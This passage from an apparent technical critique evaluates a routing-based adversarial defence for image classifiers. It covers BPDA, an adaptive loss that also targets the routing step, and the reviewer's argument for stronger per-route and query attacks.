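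Most of that gain comes from the routing. Without the frequency split, the average was still 29.4%, and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack rose slightly, from 13.6% to 15.1%. The split helped mainly against the ℓ2 attack, where it raised accuracy from 23.6% to 33.8%.

The choice of one route out of six has no useful derivative, so an ordinary gradient attack could fail for that reason alone. Xie and colleagues used BPDA, replacing the hard choice with a weighted mixture of the routes in the backward pass. They then designed an adaptive attack that tries to mislead the routing as well as the final classification:

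$$L_{\text{adv}}=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda L_{\text{domain}}.$$

The first term rewards a wrong label, the second rewards a wrong route, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. As $\lambda$ rose, the small classifier's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell almost to zero, but the whole model's accuracy didn't fall under any of the seven attacks. Xie and colleagues give two reasons: a perturbation that imitates another group of attacks is processed by filters trained against that group, and the two goals pull the gradient in different directions.

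The second reason weakens the test. An attacker only needs a wrong label, so adding the second goal can make the attack worse than the standard one, as it apparently did here. A stronger version would run a separate search for each of the six routes, looking for an image that takes that route and gets a wrong label, and count the model as fooled if any search succeeds. A query attack would also help because it needs no substitute for the routing step, and none of the seven attacks in the evaluation is a query attack.
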